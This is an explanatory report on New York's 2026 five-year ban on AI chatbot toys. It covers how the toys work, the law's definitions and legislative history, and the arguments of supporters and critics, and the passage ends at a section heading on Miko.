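# Reactions to New York's five-year ban on AI chatbot toys

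## What New York banned and when the ban starts

A chatbot toy is a doll, stuffed animal, robot or other plaything that uses artificial intelligence to talk with a child. On 24 November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that forbids anyone to make, distribute or sell such toys in the state for five years. The ban takes effect on 22 February 2027, so it does not cover the 2026 holiday season, and ends in February 2032 unless the legislature renews it. California's legislature had already passed its own four-year moratorium, or temporary ban, according to the California State Senate.

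Governor Hochul presented the law as both a warning to consumers and a ban. At a news conference reported in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026), she warned parents that some toys "can be harmful to your children". The case for the ban rested largely on product tests, especially those by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group. In PIRG's tests, some toys discussed sex or told the tester where to look for matches.

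### How a chatbot toy works

Older talking toys play only phrases that the manufacturer recorded and stored in them. The child triggers a phrase by squeezing a paw or pulling a string. A parent could listen to every phrase in a few minutes before giving the toy as a present. These toys need no internet connection and collect no information about the child.

Almost none of what a chatbot toy says is stored in the toy. Its microphone picks up the child's voice, in some toys whenever the toy is on and in others only after the child presses a button or says a wake word. The toy sends the sound over the home's wifi to remote servers, where one program turns the speech into text and another passes the text to a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Toy makers seldom build their own language model and usually pay a supplier, such as OpenAI, to use one.

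Along with the child's words, the model receives instructions from the toy maker that the child never hears. These set the character's name and manner and list subjects to avoid. The software usually adds the earlier part of the conversation, and often some stored facts about the child, such as a pet's name, because a language model by itself keeps nothing from one request to the next. The model then generates a reply one fragment at a time, using probabilities it learned from an enormous amount of text. Speech software turns the reply into the character's voice, and the toy plays it, typically within a few seconds.

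Nobody at the toy company writes a chatbot toy's replies, and nobody can check them before the child hears them. If a recorded-phrase toy has an unsuitable line, a tester can find it and the maker can remove it, but a chatbot toy may answer the same question well one day and badly the next. Companies try to make bad answers rarer with guardrails, which are the filters, instructions and training meant to keep a chatbot's replies suitable for children.

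The toys also collect data from the child's own sessions and from background talk in the room, and at least some models share it with outside firms for analytics and advertising, according to a 2 June 2026 release from the office of State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the Brooklyn Democrat who sponsored the bill (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*, 2026). The release adds that two US senators discovered a website in February 2026 from which anyone could download thousands of items of data about particular children's conversations with Miko, a robot that big-box stores were selling for less than $150. Some toys can also scan a child's face, the governor's office said. Gounardes was arguing for a bill, and his release gives no estimate of how many toys record background talk or share data, so it is better evidence that toys can do these things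 than that most do.

### What the law forbids

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is two pages long. It is difficult mainly because lawmakers assembled its definitions from older statutes with other purposes. Under the act, a chatbot toy is a "children's toy" that has an "AI companion" "embedded in or integrated with" it, and both the toy and companion terms come from those older statutes.

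"AI companion" comes from a New York law of 2025 on chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants. As Nelson Mullins, a law firm, explained in *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, that law took effect on 5 November 2025. It obliges companies to remind users that they are not talking to a human being, and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), covers a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with its user, platonic companionship included. The system must do this in three ways:

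- by keeping information from earlier sessions, and the user's preferences, to personalise the exchange and keep the user engaged;
- by asking questions about emotions that the user did not prompt;
- by sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The definition joins its three conditions with "and", so on a plain reading a product must meet all of them. A bear is an AI companion if its maker designed it to remember that a child's grandmother is ill, ask at breakfast whether the child still feels sad about it, and carry on the conversation from there. A talking globe that answers questions about rivers and then forgets them probably is not, even if both toys use the same language model. People disagree about how many of the toys now on sale meet all three conditions.

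The 2025 definition also excludes customer-service systems, systems that businesses use only internally, and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Few toys would fit these exclusions, though the maker of a homework robot might claim the last one. The definition does not mention the internet, so a toy that ran a small language model on its own chip would also be banned if it met the other conditions. News reports, following the governor's office, describe the banned products as internet-connected toys, and today's chatbot toys generally are connected.

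The legislature defined "children's toy" by reference to 15 USC 2057c, a section of federal law on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. That section defines a children's toy as a consumer product that the manufacturer designed or intended for a child of 12 or younger to use in play. The manufacturer's own statement about age, such as a label, counts only if it is reasonable, so printing "14+" on a plush rabbit's box would not by itself exempt the toy. The other factors are how the packaging and advertising present the product, whether consumers commonly recognise it as meant for children of that age, and the age guidelines of the federal product-safety commission's staff.

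The law forbids manufacturing, exchanging, holding for sale, distributing or selling a chatbot toy in New York. Shopkeepers are most likely to overlook the ban on holding toys for sale. The text has no exception for stock bought before the ban, so a shop that still has a chatbot toy on the shelf on 22 February 2027 breaks the law even if nobody buys it. The ban covers online sellers as well as physical shops, Hughes reported. The law does not forbid buying or owning a chatbot toy, so families can keep the ones they have.

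The state's attorney general, Letitia James, is responsible for enforcing the law. The attorney general may sue an operator that has broken the law or is about to, and may ask the court to order the operator to stop and to impose civil penalties of up to $15,000 per day for each violation. The state does not have to prove that any child was harmed, and a judge can order the operator to stop while the case is pending. The text does not give parents a right to sue.

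Lawmakers seem to have carried the penalty over from the 2025 companion law, which has the same daily ceiling. A single violation that lasted thirty days could cost $450,000. The text does not specify whether each toy sold, each model, or each shop that stocks it counts as a separate violation, which would greatly affect the total.

The ban applies to any person or business, but the attorney general can sue only an "operator", defined in the text as whoever operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy. A toy maker that runs its own chatbot service easily fits that definition. A shop that only stocks the toy fits it less well, and lawyers can argue either way.

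### From first draft to signature

Gounardes was still drafting the bill when McDonough (2026) reported on it for the magazine *City & State* in early March. At a public event that Sunday, the senator, a father of three small children, had compared AI toys to an episode of *The Twilight Zone*. He did not yet know who would sponsor the bill in the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, and it was unclear whether Hochul would support it.

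The bill that Gounardes introduced on 10 March differed from the eventual law in ways that still cause confusion. The first print, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) by the New York State Senate, ordered the secretary of state, the commissioner of mental health, the attorney general and the head of the state's digital-governance office to study chatbot toys while the ban was in force. They were to publish a report within four years of the start of the ban, which would have left lawmakers about a year to read it before the ban expired. The topics included the toys' educational value, the emotional dependency they might create, the replies they give to a child in danger, and whether parents use the parental controls. The study was also to cover business practices, including subscriptions, virtual currencies, and the use of outside firms to transcribe children's speech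 or train AI models on it.

None of this became law. Assemblymember Rebecca Kassay, a Democrat from Port Jefferson on Long Island, introduced a matching bill on 24 April, and the study was dropped while the bill was in the Assembly's committees. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) shows the successive versions, and FastDemocracy's *A 11144* (2026), a bill tracker's page, gives the dates. The 8 May print omits the study, and the 14 May print also omits the severability clause, a provision meant to keep the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. That last Assembly print, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same wording as the version the Senate passed.

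The final version of the bill also starts the ban ninety days after signing, up from sixty in the March version. It allows the attorney general to sue only operators, while the March version would have allowed suits against anyone who broke the law.

The Senate had passed the bill by 2 June, and that day the Assembly replaced its own version with the Senate's. That version passed before the session closed later that week. Pluribus News reported in *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* that lawmakers cited risks to children's privacy and emotional health.

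Gounardes's release of 2 June nevertheless said, in the same sentence that announced the five-year moratorium, that an "interagency task force" would study the toys during the ban. Two legislative trackers also describe the law incorrectly. MultiState's newsletter *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* mentioned a task force in its June summary, and LegiPlex's page *New York Senate Bill S09408* (2026) still describes the four-year study. By the signing, the language had become vaguer. BKReader's *New York Introduces Five-Year Ban on AI Chatbot Toys* describes a pause that allows time for further examination, but does not name anyone who must carry it out. State agencies or universities may well study the toys before 2032, but the law does not require them to. Unless the legislature commissions a report separately, it could have to decide on renewal without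 one.

Hochul signed the bill, S.9408A/A.11144B, at Grandma's Place in Harlem on 24 November 2026, nearly six months after the legislature voted for it. Such a delay is ordinary in New York, where, as MultiState explained, a governor can ask the legislature to hold bills back until late in the year. The ban starts 90 days after the signing, on 22 February 2027, and lasts five years. It therefore ends in February 2032, a few weeks later than Hughes reported when he wrote that it lasts "through 2031."

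New York governors can also negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, which the legislature then passes as a "chapter amendment", often in January. Hochul did this in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, the state's law on the most powerful AI models. The accounts of the toy law's signing mention no such agreement. *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026), a summary of the governor's announcement by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, gives the same ninety days, five years and penalty that the legislature had approved in June.

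Hochul had signed a separate law in October, which Yanes reported in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (2026). It forbids companies to offer users under 18 certain chatbot features, including posing as human, flattery, unprompted questions about feelings and sexually explicit talk. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The definitions in its text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) by the New York State Senate, look broad enough to cover a talking toy in the seven weeks before the toy ban begins.

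Both laws add an "Article 48" to the General Business Law, each with sections numbered from 1800. The legislature will probably have to renumber one of them, and the bill that does so could also make other changes to the toy ban.

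## The case for the ban, as its supporters make it

Hochul defended the ban as protection for families who cannot tell what they are buying. In a statement quoted the day after the signing in *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026), she said parents should not have to worry about "dangerous chatbots disguised as toys". Kassay, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, said consumer protections "must keep up with rapidly evolving technologies", Hughes reported.

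These are short statements for a press event. Supporters had made the fuller argument earlier, mainly in Gounardes's June release, PIRG's comments on its tests and *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids*, an advisory from Fairplay, an American group that campaigns on children's use of technology. The advisory dates from November 2025, a year before the signing, so it is not a reaction to the law, but it makes the child-development case most fully. Paediatricians and parents' groups also joined the debate through it. Fairplay counts 78 organisations and 80 experts as signatories, including the campaign group Mothers Against Media Addiction, the developmental paediatrician Jenny Radesky, and Michelle Ponti, who chairs the Canadian Paediatric Society's task force on digital health. The doctors signed as individuals, not on behalf of their professional bodies.

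No single supporter lays the whole argument out in order, but together their statements amount to this:

1. Young children trust their toys and cannot judge what a chatbot tells them.
2. The language models in the toys are ones that AI companies built for adults.
3. Toy makers have failed to keep those models suitable for children.
4. No regulator checks a toy for psychological harm before it goes on sale.
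5. A company should therefore have to show that a chatbot toy is safe before selling it.

The first four are factual claims, and evidence could overturn any of them. The conclusion also depends on a judgment about who bears the burden of proof, which testing toys cannot settle. Someone could accept all four claims and still think the state should wait for proof of harm or require only a warning label.

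### The factual claims

The evidence about trust is strongest for the youngest children. Children under five cannot yet tell AI from humans, according to a June release published for Gounardes by the New York State Senate. Fairplay adds that young children are naturally trusting because healthy development depends on secure relationships with their caregivers. A toy with a warm voice benefits from that trust, and some companies appeal to it openly. Curio's plush toy Gabbo tells children that it is their "friendly, trustworthy buddy".

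Fairplay also cites a finding that 75% of children aged 3 to 10 believe that Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, always tells the truth. The figure comes from a 2017 paper by Druga and colleagues, who called their work "initial explorations" in the subtitle. They studied an older kind of voice assistant, so the result makes the claim about chatbot toys plausible but does not measure it. It supports the claim even less for the older children the ban covers, since a ten-year-old who overrates Alexa's accuracy does not necessarily mistake it for a friend.

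R.J. Cross, who directs PIRG's campaign on life online, focuses more on where the models come from. "There's no reason to throw general-purpose large language models at our children," she told Newsweek. She objects that AI companies describe these models as products for adults and then sell toy makers access to them. OpenAI, for example, has said that ChatGPT is not for children under 13. Gounardes made the same point about OpenAI's partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie. An age limit on ChatGPT does not by itself make a toy unsafe, though, because the toy maker adds its own instructions and filters, and the toy's safety depends on whether those work.

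Supporters say that the toys' guardrails do not work reliably. PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report, and two of them gave sexually explicit answers, with filters that weakened as the conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Cross said only that toy makers are "not always capable" of putting the right guardrails in place, and PIRG judged the guardrails strong on at least one toy, Curio's plush rocket Grok. The supporters' better reason for banning the whole category is that a parent in a shop cannot tell which toys are well guarded.

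Many of Fairplay's objections would apply even if every filter worked. It argues that companies program the toys to keep children happy, so the toys smooth over the small conflicts that teach children to get along with people. The toys may also replace better play. A child has to invent an ordinary teddy bear's side of the conversation, but a chatbot toy supplies that side and keeps prompting the child to continue. According to Gounardes's release, the risks are most acute for children who are isolated or who have depression, anxiety or autism.

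Supporters are also suspicious of how companies make money from the toys. Some toys come with subscriptions, virtual currencies or features behind a paywall. Gounardes finds these "particularly disturbing" in a product that a child may find hard to put down. Fairplay fears that companies could use what children confide in their toys to pitch upgrades, which the children would then beg their parents to buy. *AI During the Holiday*, a guide from the consumer-rights group Public Citizen, warns that criminals could hack a toy and use the stolen data to make fake audio and video of the child.

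Nobody yet knows how much lasting harm AI toys do, as Fairplay admits, or what happens when a child deeply trusts one while first learning how relationships work. Fairplay infers from general research on child development that the damage could be severe. That inference is a reasonable ground for concern, but no study has followed children who grew up with these toys.

Gounardes's release calls chatbot toys "virtually unregulated", which is true only in a narrow sense. The same release mentions that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has opened an inquiry into seven chatbot developers. PIRG itself said in 2025 that existing consumer-protection and privacy laws cover AI products and that regulators should enforce them (The National, 2025). Those laws mostly let an agency act after a company has misled someone or misused data. Supporters say the law lacks a check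 on a toy's conversation before a child hears it, comparable to the federal limits on the chemicals in its plastic.

### Who has to prove what

A company can sell most consumer goods until somebody shows they are dangerous, but a drug maker must first show that a medicine is safe and effective. Supporters of the ban want chatbot toys treated more like medicines. Their argument is precautionary, meaning that they see serious uncertainty about harm as a reason to hold a product back. According to Gounardes's release, the toys "have not yet been proven safe". Fairplay objects that companies market them as safe, and even as good for learning, before independent researchers have assessed them. Joe Frost, chief adviser to the British non-profit Alliance4Children, welcomed the New York law, saying that "children must never be the testing ground" for such technology.

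One argument for applying this stricter standard to toys, but not to most new gadgets, is that there is little to lose by waiting. In November 2025 Cross contrasted rushing out AI products that might help cure childhood cancer with rushing out teddy bears with chatbots in them. The companies selling the bears, she said in ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*, "haven't even gotten the basics right". Fairplay likewise puts the educational benefit at a few facts or words of vocabulary, and notes that families can buy ordinary toys with none of these risks. If that is right, a mistaken ban would deprive children of a minor amusement for five years, while mistakenly allowing the toys could affect how some of them learn to relate to other people. The argument would be weaker if the toys turned out to teach children a good deal.

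Gounardes also answers by pointing to history. He describes the toys as the latest case of technology companies that "put profits before kids' safety" and leave families to deal with the consequences. On this view, lawmakers already tried waiting for proof with earlier products, and they got it only after the harm had happened.

The case is weakest on what would count as proof that a toy is safe. Gounardes has not named a test that a toy could pass, and Fairplay's advisory does not contain one. The harms that worry Fairplay most would take years to appear, and researchers can observe them only in children who use the toys. Gounardes said at the signing that the pause gives New York time to study the effects and develop safeguards, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York*. His argument depends on such a study, but the final law does not order one.

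### A pause, or no such toys at all

Supporters agree less on what should follow the ban than on the ban itself. Cross likes the New York law partly because it is temporary. She told Newsweek that it gives AI companies, toy makers, retailers and regulators time to work out what role AI should play in children's lives, "if any". She said there could be room for toys that are really educational tools, but the ones on sale now are general-purpose chatbots designed to be a child's friend.

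By contrast, Fairplay urges families in its advisory to avoid AI toys altogether, and does not describe an improved version that it would accept. The groups differ because they see the harm differently. Engineers may be able to stop a toy bear from explaining how to light a match, but if the harm is that a small child confides in a machine, a more polite and reliable machine could make it worse. Sherrie Rollins Westin, who runs Sesame Workshop, the organisation behind *Sesame Street*, gave a similar reason for refusing to make an AI-powered Elmo. She said it might compete with the bond between child and adult. She was explaining her company's decision, a week before the signing, and did not call for a ban.

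Senator Gounardes has sounded both opposed to chatbot toys and open to allowing them later. In March he said there was "no way in hell" that a teddy bear or a Barbie should have a chatbot in it, according to Route Fifty's *New York lawmaker wants moratorium on sale of AI chatbot-enabled kids’ toys* (2026). By June he was calling the ban a "temporary pause", after which lawmakers could extend it or allow the toys, perhaps under new rules. These positions are compatible, but it is less clear what evidence would persuade him to allow the toys in 2032.

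Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on media and technology, recommended in January that no child of five or under have an AI toy, and that parents use extreme caution before buying one for a child aged 6 to 12 (Common Sense Media, 2026). This age-based advice fits the evidence on trust better than a single rule for everyone up to 12, but it would leave most of the market open. In June the group's founder, James Steyer, called a separate New York bill on chatbots a "huge victory for kids and families" (City & State, 2026), but that does not show that he backed the toy ban.

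### What supporters asked for next

Frost hoped that other states would copy New York. Nine days after the signing, consumer advocates were pressing states to do so, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026). In April, before New York had its ban, Congressman Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill to ban the manufacture, import, sale and distribution of children's toys with AI chatbots nationwide. His office's *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026) gives reasons similar to those of the New York sponsors, including that the toys use models whose own makers say young children should not use them.

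PIRG makes milder requests, mainly of companies. It wants them to stop designing toys as children's friends, be more open about their safety measures and give parents more controls. It also wants OpenAI and Mattel to publish more about their partnership before any product goes on sale. These steps would make toys easier to judge, but they fall short of the independent testing before sale that the argument about the burden of proof implies.

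Hochul next plans to propose safety standards for the most advanced AI models in her annual address in January, Hughes reported. They would include a requirement that AI companies let independent experts check that they follow the rules.

### The objection about parents' choice

A ban takes the decision away from parents, many of whom might have decided differently. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of parents had bought or considered buying an AI toy, and many hoped the toys would help their children learn or behave well. But according to Gounardes's release, nearly two-thirds of parents worry that AI toys will cut into time with friends and family, and 63% expect them to reduce other kinds of play. Parents with these worries may still want to choose for themselves.

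In the press coverage of the signing, no supporter of the law, including Governor Hochul, replied directly to this objection. Part of a reply follows from their premises, though. A parent's choice protects a child only if the parent can find out what the toy will say, and nobody can hear a chatbot toy's replies in advance. Hochul came near this point when she said that children were hearing harmful talk from "a toy that you trust with your child". A purchase can also affect other families. Fairplay points out that a toy may record visiting children whose parents never agreed to it.

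If parents lack information, however, that is usually a reason to give them better information. Labels, published test results and stronger parental controls would all leave the decision to parents. To justify a ban, supporters have to argue either that no label could tell parents enough about a product whose answers keep changing, or that an artificial friend is bad for a young child no matter how well informed the parents are. Fairplay comes close to making the second argument, but Cross, who makes an exception for educational toys, does not.

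For the 2026 holidays, the state is still relying on parents' judgment. Hochul advised shoppers to find out before buying whether a toy contains an AI companion, what data it collects, and how freely it can converse with a child.

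## The case against the ban, as the toy industry and other critics make it

The Toy Association, the main trade body of US toy makers, opposes moratoriums and favours studying the issue. In its statement on the signing, it also said it is developing safety guidelines for AI toys, according to *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026), a page on The Dispute Index, a website that tracks public disputes.

The Toy Association was already working on the guidelines by 24 March, two weeks after Gounardes introduced his bill. Its update for members, *AI in Toys* (2026), promised "rigorous, voluntary" guidelines written with toy companies and outside lawyers, but did not say what they would contain. Eight months later they were still unfinished, so lawmakers had no industry standard to weigh against a ban. The association has not said whether companies would have to test a toy's conversation before selling it.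 Since the guidelines are voluntary, a company could ignore them without breaking any law.

The industry has some earlier voluntary guidance. BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for American businesses, has drawn up a "risk matrix" for companies that use generative AI in online services for children. Toy, gaming, food and streaming brands worked on it for 15 months. It is meant to help companies spot risks in advertising, privacy and safety.

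Few organisations opposed the toy bans on the record. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's four-year moratorium, SB 867, in September. *SB 867* (2026), a page on the bill by the news organisation CalMatters, reproduces the official list of opponents as of 26 August. The only two listed are the California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns against what it considers excessive litigation. The list includes no toy company, teachers' group or disability organisation. The bill passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1.

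The Toy Association is not on that list either, but trade bodies often lobby in private, so its absence does not mean that it was indifferent. In June, its *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026) described its work with an industry coalition on two wider California bills, which covered companion chatbots in all kinds of products. The Business Council of New York State's memo of 9 May, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026), attacked a separate, wider bill on chatbots for minors, not the toy ban.

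Most of the detailed criticism therefore comes from California and is about a different text. Some of the objections apply equally to New York's law, while others depend on wording that is not in it.

### Toy makers already have rules to follow

Giella reported that Hochul justified the ban by referring to "unregulated artificial intelligence". Toy makers dispute that they are unregulated. The Toy Association, in a statement it reaffirmed in October 2025, points out that all toys sold in the United States must meet more than 100 safety standards and tests. Companies that collect personal information online from children under 13 must also obey COPPA, the federal children's privacy law. ASTM, a body that writes technical standards, provides further guidance for internet-connected products. On this view, a company that misuses a child's data is already breaking the law, and the remedy is to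 enforce the law against that company.

This is a good answer to some of the privacy complaints, and even PIRG accepts that existing privacy and consumer-protection laws cover AI products. It is a much weaker answer to complaints about what the toys say. The association describes the 100 standards as protecting "the physical safety of children at play", and COPPA deals with data, so a toy could comply with both and still tell a four-year-old how to strike a match.

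Even on privacy, the rules suit older products better. The association praises the Federal Trade Commission for accepting voice-activated toys whose makers delete each recording promptly once the toy has recognised the request. That works well for a toy that only responds to commands. But an AI companion, as New York defines it, keeps information from one session to the next, so its maker could delete the recording of a child's voice and still keep a written record of what the child confided.

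Julie Samuels, who runs the technology industry group Tech:NYC, told Route Fifty in March that New York should first pass a comprehensive data privacy law, so that "more targeted proposals around things like games and toys" could build on it. Gounardes had not yet published his bill, so she was responding only to the idea, and she did not reject a toy law outright. She argued that New York lacks consistent rules on how companies use personal data. That gap makes it harder to argue that existing law is enough, but a privacy law would not control what a toy says either.

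### Careful makers and careless ones

The fullest criticism of a toy ban comes from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, which sent comments to California's legislature in March. Its *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the bill would ban toys with content filters and parental controls along with toys that have neither. Companies would then gain nothing by making safer toys than their rivals.

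Reason Foundation contrasts a ban with the way California regulates other dangers in toys, which is to identify a hazard, set a standard and hold manufacturers to it. If a toy's paint is toxic, the company can change the paint and keep selling the toy, but under a ban, a company that fixes its chatbot's bad answers still can't sell the toy.

The objection applies to New York too, because the quality of a toy's filters makes no difference under the state's definition. But on a plain reading, the law bans only toys that meet all three of its conditions, so a company could keep a toy on the market by removing one feature, such as the memory of earlier sessions. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make toys less like friends, but no reason to improve their filters. That suits critics such as Fairplay, who object mainly to artificial friendship, but it does little for a parent worried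 about what a toy might say about matches, since a toy with poor filters and no memory of earlier sessions would remain on sale.

Supporters of California's bill defended it in similar terms. The state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics wrote that the bill "does not prohibit educational technologies or ordinary interactive toys" and was aimed at products built to simulate companionship, according to a legislative staff analysis, *SB 867* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, relied more on the toys' record. In *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, his office blamed a lack of proper guardrails. That isn't true of every toy, because PIRG found strong guardrails on at least one.

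Reason Foundation had a stronger argument when it objected to the breadth of the California bill. The version it read covered any product designed for play by anyone under 18, which might have included tutoring tools and learning platforms with games in them. The Civil Justice Association likewise complained that companies could not tell which products counted as toys. California's lawmakers later narrowed the definition to physical products for children under 16. New York's definition covers only products for children up to age 12 and comes from an established federal statute, so this complaint is much weaker there.

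### What children might lose

Reason Foundation also warns that a ban would deny children "potentially beneficial technologies", but it does not cite a study in which a chatbot toy taught children anything. This is a serious gap in the case against the ban, because evidence that the toys helped children to read or speak would undercut supporters' claim that families lose little by waiting.

Governor Newsom gave a broader reason for letting young people use chatbots when he vetoed a different bill in 2025. That bill would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared it might amount to a total ban for minors. He wrote that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether", according to CalMatters' page on the toy bill.

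A year after the veto, Newsom signed the toy moratorium. The two decisions can be reconciled, because his veto message was about adolescents, who need to learn how to judge what an AI system tells them, and a teddy bear is a poor way to teach that to a three-year-old. The reasoning in the veto message does apply to some extent to the oldest children New York's law covers. An eleven-year-old could benefit from supervised practice with a chatbot, but parents and schools can still provide that on a computer under the toy ban.

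### Whether a pause teaches anyone anything

Both sides say they want safety standards, but they disagree about whether the toys should stay on sale while the standards are being written. Reason Foundation predicts that lawmakers will be "no closer to a framework" when California's ban expires on 1 January 2031, and that the industry may be short of investment by then. It wants the state to spend those years writing standards with manufacturers, and argues that a freeze would leave manufacturers with less to contribute. A company with toys in thousands of homes can see which questions get past its filters instead of having to guess.

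Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the California bill, replied that the moratorium "does not chill innovation" and gives experts time to develop safety standards and consumer protections. Gounardes makes the same argument for New York's pause. On the industry's lost investment, Joe Frost of Alliance4Children told Newsweek that children's welfare "must come before commercial interests".

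The critics' prediction is plausible because neither state has assigned anyone to do a study. New York's lawmakers kept the ban, which the Toy Association opposes, but dropped the study from their bill, which was the part closest to what the association asks for. California's act adds a definition of "toy", a ban and an end date to an existing chatbot law, and does not order a study either. Children Now's reply describes what people could do during the ban, but neither law ensures that anyone will do it.

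Still, a sales ban does not prevent anyone from writing a standard. Companies can keep learning from customers wherever the toys remain legal, and researchers can study toys that families already own. The industry did not produce a standard during the years of open sales, and the Toy Association's guidelines are still unfinished.

Both sides can cite FoloToy's Kumma bear. CALPIRG, PIRG's California affiliate, told legislators that the bear discussed sexual topics with PIRG's researchers and gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. It said the bear temporarily came off the shelves after PIRG reported this. Critics of the ban can point out that outsiders found the problems because the toy was on sale, and that publicity brought a quick response. To supporters, the episode shows that families had been buying the bear before anyone outside the company had checked it.

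### Different rules in different states

A company that sells toys nationally would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. The Toy Association counted more than 100 AI-related bills, many of which could affect children's devices, in over 30 states between December 2025 and late March 2026. By June, at least ten states had passed laws that year on companion chatbots or similar technology.

New York's and California's toy bans already differ. A robot designed for 14-year-olds falls outside New York's ban but within California's. California also uses a looser test than New York's three conditions: whether a chatbot is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. A toy that never asks about feelings unprompted might therefore be legal in New York but not in California. Smaller companies would have the most trouble paying for the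 legal advice they would need.

The Toy Association told its members that a White House framework published in March urged Congress to avoid a "fragmented, state-by-state regulatory landscape". But the framework also called for stronger protection of minors and for letting states address local concerns, so it does not clearly count against a state ban on chatbot toys.

Differences between state laws cause the most trouble when each state requires a different design, and even then a company can sometimes follow the strictest rule everywhere. Oregon requires chatbots to remind users every three hours to take a break, and Washington requires an hourly reminder that they are talking to AI. A toy that gave both reminders every hour would satisfy both states. A company can comply with a ban without redesigning its toy, though it loses its sales in that state. The objection to differing state laws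 also supports national rules, but not necessarily permissive ones. Congressman Moore's bill would give toy makers a single national rule in the form of a ban.

### Foreign makers and unwitting shops

Reason Foundation expects foreign manufacturers to keep building chatbot toys "without regard for California law", while the law restricts local companies that are trying to build them responsibly. Critics of New York's ban could add that, because New York's law does not forbid buying a chatbot toy, a parent who cannot find one in a shop might order it from an overseas seller whom the attorney general would struggle to sue. That toy could be worse than the one the ban removed.

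New York's ban formally covers imports too, but enforcement remains a practical worry. How much it matters depends on how many parents would order chatbot toys from abroad, which nobody can measure before the ban starts. If one family in ten did so and the rest bought ordinary bears, far fewer children would have chatbot toys, though the toys those few had might be less safe. Supporters who think all chatbot toys are harmful would accept that result, but it would be harder to accept for someone who thinks well-made ones are harmless.

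The California Retailers Association had a narrower complaint. It opposed SB 867 "unless amended" to make shops liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy. A shopkeeper cannot easily tell from the box whether a toy's software remembers earlier conversations. California's lawmakers did not add the word "knowingly", and people injured by a violation there can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus lawyers' fees. The Civil Justice Association predicted that unclear definitions combined with private lawsuits would burden even companies trying to comply.

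New York shops probably face a smaller risk of a lawsuit, because parents there cannot sue and the attorney general can sue only operators.

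## What toy makers and AI model suppliers changed

Toy makers that run their own chatbot services are the companies most exposed to New York's law, because they most easily fit its definition of an operator, but they have said little about it. The day after the signing, Giella listed five companies whose toys the ban could affect (Miko, Curio, FoloToy, Ebloma and Alilo) and quoted none of them on the law. Neither these five nor Contixo, which makes a talking plush cat that several retailers had just dropped, appears to have announced a plan for New York. They have until 22 February 2027 to change their toys or stop selling them in the state.

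The changes that outsiders have documented at some companies came before the ban was signed, and the clearest followed an embarrassing product test. Companies may also have expected a ban, since Gounardes introduced his bill in March 2026 and Newsom signed California's moratorium in September, but none of the six has publicly given that as a reason.

### FoloToy and the Kumma bear

FoloToy, a Singapore company, sells plush toys such as the Kumma teddy bear and the Momo panda for about $100 and markets them for children as young as three. A removable box inside each toy handles the conversation. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o when PIRG first tested it, according to *The New Wild West of AI Kids’ Toys*.

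PIRG published those tests in November 2025 in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Within days, OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models, and FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys. FoloToy carried out an internal safety audit and then changed the bear, Kumma, Combs reported in *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns*. The bear was on sale again by December, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

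The changes seem to have worked. In PIRG's 2026 tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats, Daily Voice reported. No other toy among the six has such a well-documented improvement. FoloToy withdrew and relaunched the bear before Gounardes introduced a bill, and almost a year before Hochul signed the law.

But FoloToy has become less open about which model the bear uses. In March 2026 PIRG found that the company was still advertising access to GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, while OpenAI said FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore suggested in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that the advertising might be false, that FoloToy might have opened a new OpenAI account under another name, or that it might be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account. In November PIRG still found it unclear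 which model generated Kumma's conversation, though Giella described FoloToy's plush toys as running on ChatGPT.

A toy maker can switch models on its servers without changing the physical toy, and a new model may respond differently to the same instructions and filters. If the company doesn't disclose the switch, parents can't tell whether PIRG's good result still applies to the toy they own.

### Miko's off switch

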